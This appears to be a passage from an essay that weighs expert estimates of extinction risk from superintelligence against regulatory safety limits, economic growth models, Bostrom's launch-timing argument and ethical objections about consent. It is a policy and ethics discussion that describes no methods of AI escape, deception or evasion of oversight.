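AI Impacts, a research group, ran the survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cited. It has surveyed the field four times since 2016 and published these results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, reports that the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was about 18 per cent, pulled up by the quarter of researchers who gave 25 per cent or more.

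The survey answers date from December 2024, before most of the systems people now worry about existed. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and only about a tenth of the recipients replied. Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply, but researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found its sample through academic publications and those companies now publish less.

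Small changes in wording also change the answers a lot. In the same survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect all occupations to become automatable until 2098. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The public's answers vary even more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number.

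Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, more recently put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. In the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He knows far more about Anthropic's models than most of the researchers in the survey, but he is one person, and he didn't publish a calculation.

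Other informed people give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026 on the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and at 0.08, 1 and 2 per cent if it progressed slowly. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, some respondents thought it low, and others said nobody knew enough to give a number.

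Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a good case for the third group's view in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no similar species has built a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids partly by calculation, because they understand how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. Estimates of its risk therefore rest on personal judgement, which a number can make look like measurement. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that even Hinton, who told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

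Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such figures, because a state needs reasons it can explain to the people whose freedom it restricts. But if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, a developer can't show that its system is safe either. Which of these problems matters more depends on who has the burden of proof. The maker of a new drug or aircraft has to show that it is safe, and wouldn't get a licence by saying that nobody could estimate the chance of disaster.

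### Limits for other dangers

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, published its limits on risk in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It won't normally tolerate an activity that exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, whatever the benefits. For workers, who have some choice about the job and are paid for it, the limit is 1 in 1,000. For comparison, a Briton's chance of dying in a road accident at the time was about 1 in 17,000 a year.

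Those responsible for a risk just under the ceiling must keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth. HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable only at around 1 in a million a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces these three regions to its earlier work on nuclear power stations.

Nuclear regulators also set limits for whole accidents. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a basic limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the risk that an accident at a site would kill 100 or more people. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million a year.

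Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe say that any single failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They reached that figure by allowing one such accident in 10 million hours from all system failures combined, and assuming that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically.

A 10 per cent risk over a decade is about 1 per cent a year. The table compares this with each limit.

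| Limit | Risk per year | How many times higher 1% a year is |
|---|---|---|
| HSE ceiling for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| British nuclear accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| US goal for neighbours of a nuclear plant | about 1 in 2,000,000 | about 20,000 |
| All airliner system failures, if one flew non-stop for a year | about 1 in 1,100 | about 11 |

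The airliner comes closest, but its passengers chose to board, and a crash kills hundreds of people rather than billions. HSE's ceiling is the most natural comparison because it covers risks that other people impose. Since extinction by AI would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying that way equals the probability that it happens, which can be compared directly with HSE's ceiling. The comparison favors AI, since it treats everyone dying at once as no worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

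Engineers disagree about how to use these limits. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how their own industry handles them. HSE wrote for factories and power stations, whose owners can study thousands of past pump and valve failures. Applying its ceiling to superintelligence means comparing an informed guess with a limit designed for something closer to a measurement. A 20 per cent gap between the guess and the limit would mean nothing. A hundredfold gap is harder to dismiss, though someone who thinks the true risk is a thousandth of Hubinger's figure can consistently do so.

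### How far good decision-makers would have to cut the risk

The following figures are invented. Suppose that over ten years loss of control has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, and misuse has a 5 per cent chance, independently. The chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5 per cent.

Good decision-makers then take over everywhere. They nearly eliminate misuse, cutting it by nine tenths to 0.5 per cent, because they won't misuse the system themselves and they guard it well. They only halve the risk of losing control, to 5 per cent, because careful testing can't fully replace missing knowledge. The risk that remains is

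1 − (0.95 × 0.995) = about 5.5 per cent.

They have removed more than 60 per cent of the danger, but the remaining risk is still 55 times HSE's ceiling, which comes to about 0.1 per cent over ten years.

| Change to the example | Remaining risk | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.5% | 55 |
| Misuse disappears completely | 5.0% | 50 |
| Both risks fall by nine tenths | 1.5% | 15 |
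| Both risks fall by 99% | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| Both risks fall by 99.5% | 0.075% | 0.75 |
| Both start ten times lower, with the original cuts | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Both start a hundred times lower, with the original cuts | 0.055% | 0.55 |

Even if the decision-makers never misused superintelligence, the result would barely change. To get below the ceiling on acceptable risk, either they must remove more than 99 per cent of the starting risk, or that risk must already be small. If they reduce it only by the amounts originally assumed, it can be no more than about 0.27 per cent. Someone who believes it is that low can accept superintelligence under good management without relaxing the standard.

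Spreading the risk over ten years is also a choice. If nearly all of the 5.5 per cent risk fell in the launch year, that year's risk would be about 550 times the annual ceiling.

There is some evidence about how much risk might remain even with precautions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, with and without cost-effective precautions. The experts judged that precautions would lower every risk, but they still gave each more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. However, the study counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a bad cyberattack could cause such losses without threatening anyone's survival.

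A low calculated risk brings a further difficulty, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose a developer presents a safety argument that puts the risk at 0.05 per cent, half the ceiling. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk would then be 10 per cent, the real figure is

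(0.95 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 10) = about 0.55 per cent.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. To stay within the ceiling, the developer would need to be about 99.5 per cent sure that the argument is sound. Aircraft makers can gain that sort of confidence from millions of flights, but a superintelligence's developer would need it before running the system for the first time.

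### What growth could be worth

HSE designed its limits for activities with ordinary benefits, such as producing electricity or chemicals. Superintelligence might end poverty and most disease, so a limit designed for power stations may be too strict for it.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much danger such benefits could justify. He imagines a society that can use AI for as many years as it likes and then stop. In each year of use, consumption grows by g and humanity faces a risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has multiplied by e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones sets g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, roughly Hubinger's figure.

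The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures the wellbeing of someone who consumes c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where ū is a constant that reflects how good it is to be alive at all. A higher γ means that riches matter less to those who already have plenty. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people already are.

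Society should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, which is 10 times with these numbers. Jones estimates from how Americans trade money against safety that a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises with wealth, because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from another purchase.

| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
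|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

Two societies that agree about the danger and the growth can differ eightfold or more in the risk they should accept if their values of γ differ. When γ is 2, life is already so good that unlimited wealth would improve it by only about a sixth, whereas when γ is 1 there is no limit to how much wealth can improve it. Economists' estimates of γ vary, and none is based on people who became 55 times richer.

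The result is just as sensitive to the danger. If δ is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, below the present value of six, and none of the three societies should use AI at all. A society with γ at 1 would go from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to accepting none, because of a difference in δ that no forecaster can reliably detect.

Longer lives change the calculation more than greater wealth does. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Societies with γ at 2 or 3 should then accept a one-off extinction risk of about 25 to 30 per cent, because they value staying alive much more than extra consumption, and the AI would help them live longer.

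### The view from people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for ageing, a disease that everyone has and that will otherwise kill them.

He first considers a simple choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and disease, so that everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching then gives them a longer expected life whenever

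(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any p below about 97 per cent.

Decision-makers can also launch later, and Bostrom spends most of the paper on how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so if the risk at launch is 5.5 per cent, waiting another year benefits people now alive, on average, only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If research halves the risk every year, decision-makers should wait until it falls to about 1.5 per cent. If research takes five years to halve it, they should launch at about 5.5 per cent, the risk left in the invented example.

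Bostrom's models add discounting, quality of life and extra concern for the worst off. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, accepts that superintelligence could be wonderful but thinks rushing would destroy the benefits along with the people. He points to other hopes for the dying, including gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrow AI systems for medical research, and preserving people's brains until doctors can revive them. Brain preservation is highly speculative, but the others would reduce the harm of waiting even if they lengthened only some lives. He disagrees with Bostrom mainly about the facts. If p is close to 1 today and would fall a long way with decades of work,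 then by Bostrom's own reasoning we should wait for decades.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's paper deliberately counts only people now alive. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Humanity could last for a very long time and settle other galaxies, so a utilitarian who gives future people equal weight should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

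Both papers can be right, since they answer different questions. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent all later generations from existing. Delay deprives people now alive of their chance of a cure, but it harms later generations very little, provided that humanity survives the delay. Someone who cares equally about present and future people would therefore keep waiting long after launching had become better, on average, for most people now alive.

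Many philosophers reject that conclusion. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist don't miss anything. Others think future people matter but doubt that anyone can foresee how a decision today would affect them in a million years. A parent may also feel entitled to care more about her own child than about a trillion strangers.

Waiting is dangerous even for those who put the future first, because nuclear war or an engineered plague might end civilisation during the delay. Harford reports on AI forecasting systems that estimate the chance of a catastrophe killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at 8.5 per cent from all causes and under 5 per cent from AI. If superintelligence could prevent the catastrophes not caused by AI, the best time to launch it for the sake of the future would be when another year of safety work would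 remove less risk than another year of waiting would add. The remaining risk at that point might be very low, but it would not be zero.

### Risk without consent

Jones and Bostrom both add up benefits and dangers across people. Their critics object that this leaves out whether those people agreed to the risk. A surgeon who is certain an operation would help still has to ask the patient. According to Yudkowsky, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure, much less asked the families. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, similarly complains in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people who bear most of the risk aren't the ones deciding. She compares AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crisis.

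An average also hides how much people's interests differ by age. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has roughly a 30 per cent chance of dying within five years, and a ten-year-old has less than a 0.1 per cent chance. If superintelligence would cure them both, a five-year wait is bad for the 80-year-old unless it lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost 30 percentage points, while the child benefits if it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point. The launch date that is best on average could be a terrible gamble for the child, who cannot refuse it.

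In its strictest form, the objection holds that no benefit can justify imposing a risk of death on people who haven't consented. That would forbid even air travel, since planes fly over the houses of people who never board one, and driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians. We allow these because the risks are small, most people both impose them and benefit from them, and the victims or their families can usually get compensation. Requiring everyone's consent would also forbid many things that nearly everyone wants, because eight billion people would never agree unanimously to anything.

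A more moderate version allows people to impose small risks on one another but forbids large ones, however great the expected benefit. HSE's rules roughly do this, with a fixed limit for the public and a higher one for workers. Sir Frank Layfield, whose inquiry into a new nuclear power station led HSE to publish its first limits, wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". On this version, a risk of 5.5 per cent would be unacceptable even if Jones's and Bostrom's calculations strongly favoured taking it, because larger gains for others don't weaken a person's claim not to be gambled with.

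Supporters of a launch can reply that a halt also leads to deaths among people who didn't consent to it. Someone with incurable cancer didn't agree to wait. But most people see a difference between failing to rescue a person and putting others in danger to rescue him. A dying man may take an experimental drug at enormous risk to himself, but he may not release it into the water supply. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will deny that this difference matters in itself, and better evidence about AI won't settle that dispute.

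### What a government should pay

Elected governments have to act before philosophers agree on how much risk is acceptable. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman propose in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that governments use the cost-benefit analysis they already apply to road safety and pollution. This analysis counts only a country's present citizens and what they would pay to reduce their own risk of death.

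Reducing by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone would save, on average, 330,000 of about 330 million American lives. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US agencies use, that is worth $3.3 trillion to Americans alone. Thornley and Shulman think that measures against nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous AI could achieve such a reduction over a decade for less than $400 billion. The benefit would be about eight times the cost, though this simple calculation ignores discounting and the chance that people would have died of something else.

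The method works best for small changes in risk. In the invented example, good decision-makers reduced the risk by nine percentage points, which the method would value at about $300 trillion. That is about ten times what the United States produces in a year, and people can't pay more than they have. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones accounted for this limit by asking what share of their income people would give up. He found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was worthwhile in most of his cases, without counting future generations. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

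Thornley and Shulman believe that concern for the distant future should add only modestly to this. A government that gave future people equal weight might have to impose sacrifices that its citizens would never accept, and they would vote it out. But many citizens would pay something to help their descendants, and a government can count that willingness to pay as it counts any other.

Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk, so a government can't use it alone to decide whether to permit a launch at 5.5 per cent. It implies that a developer shouldn't launch at that level if another year's work would cut the risk by a further percentage point at a reasonable cost. HSE would require the same of a factory whose risk was already below HSE's limit.
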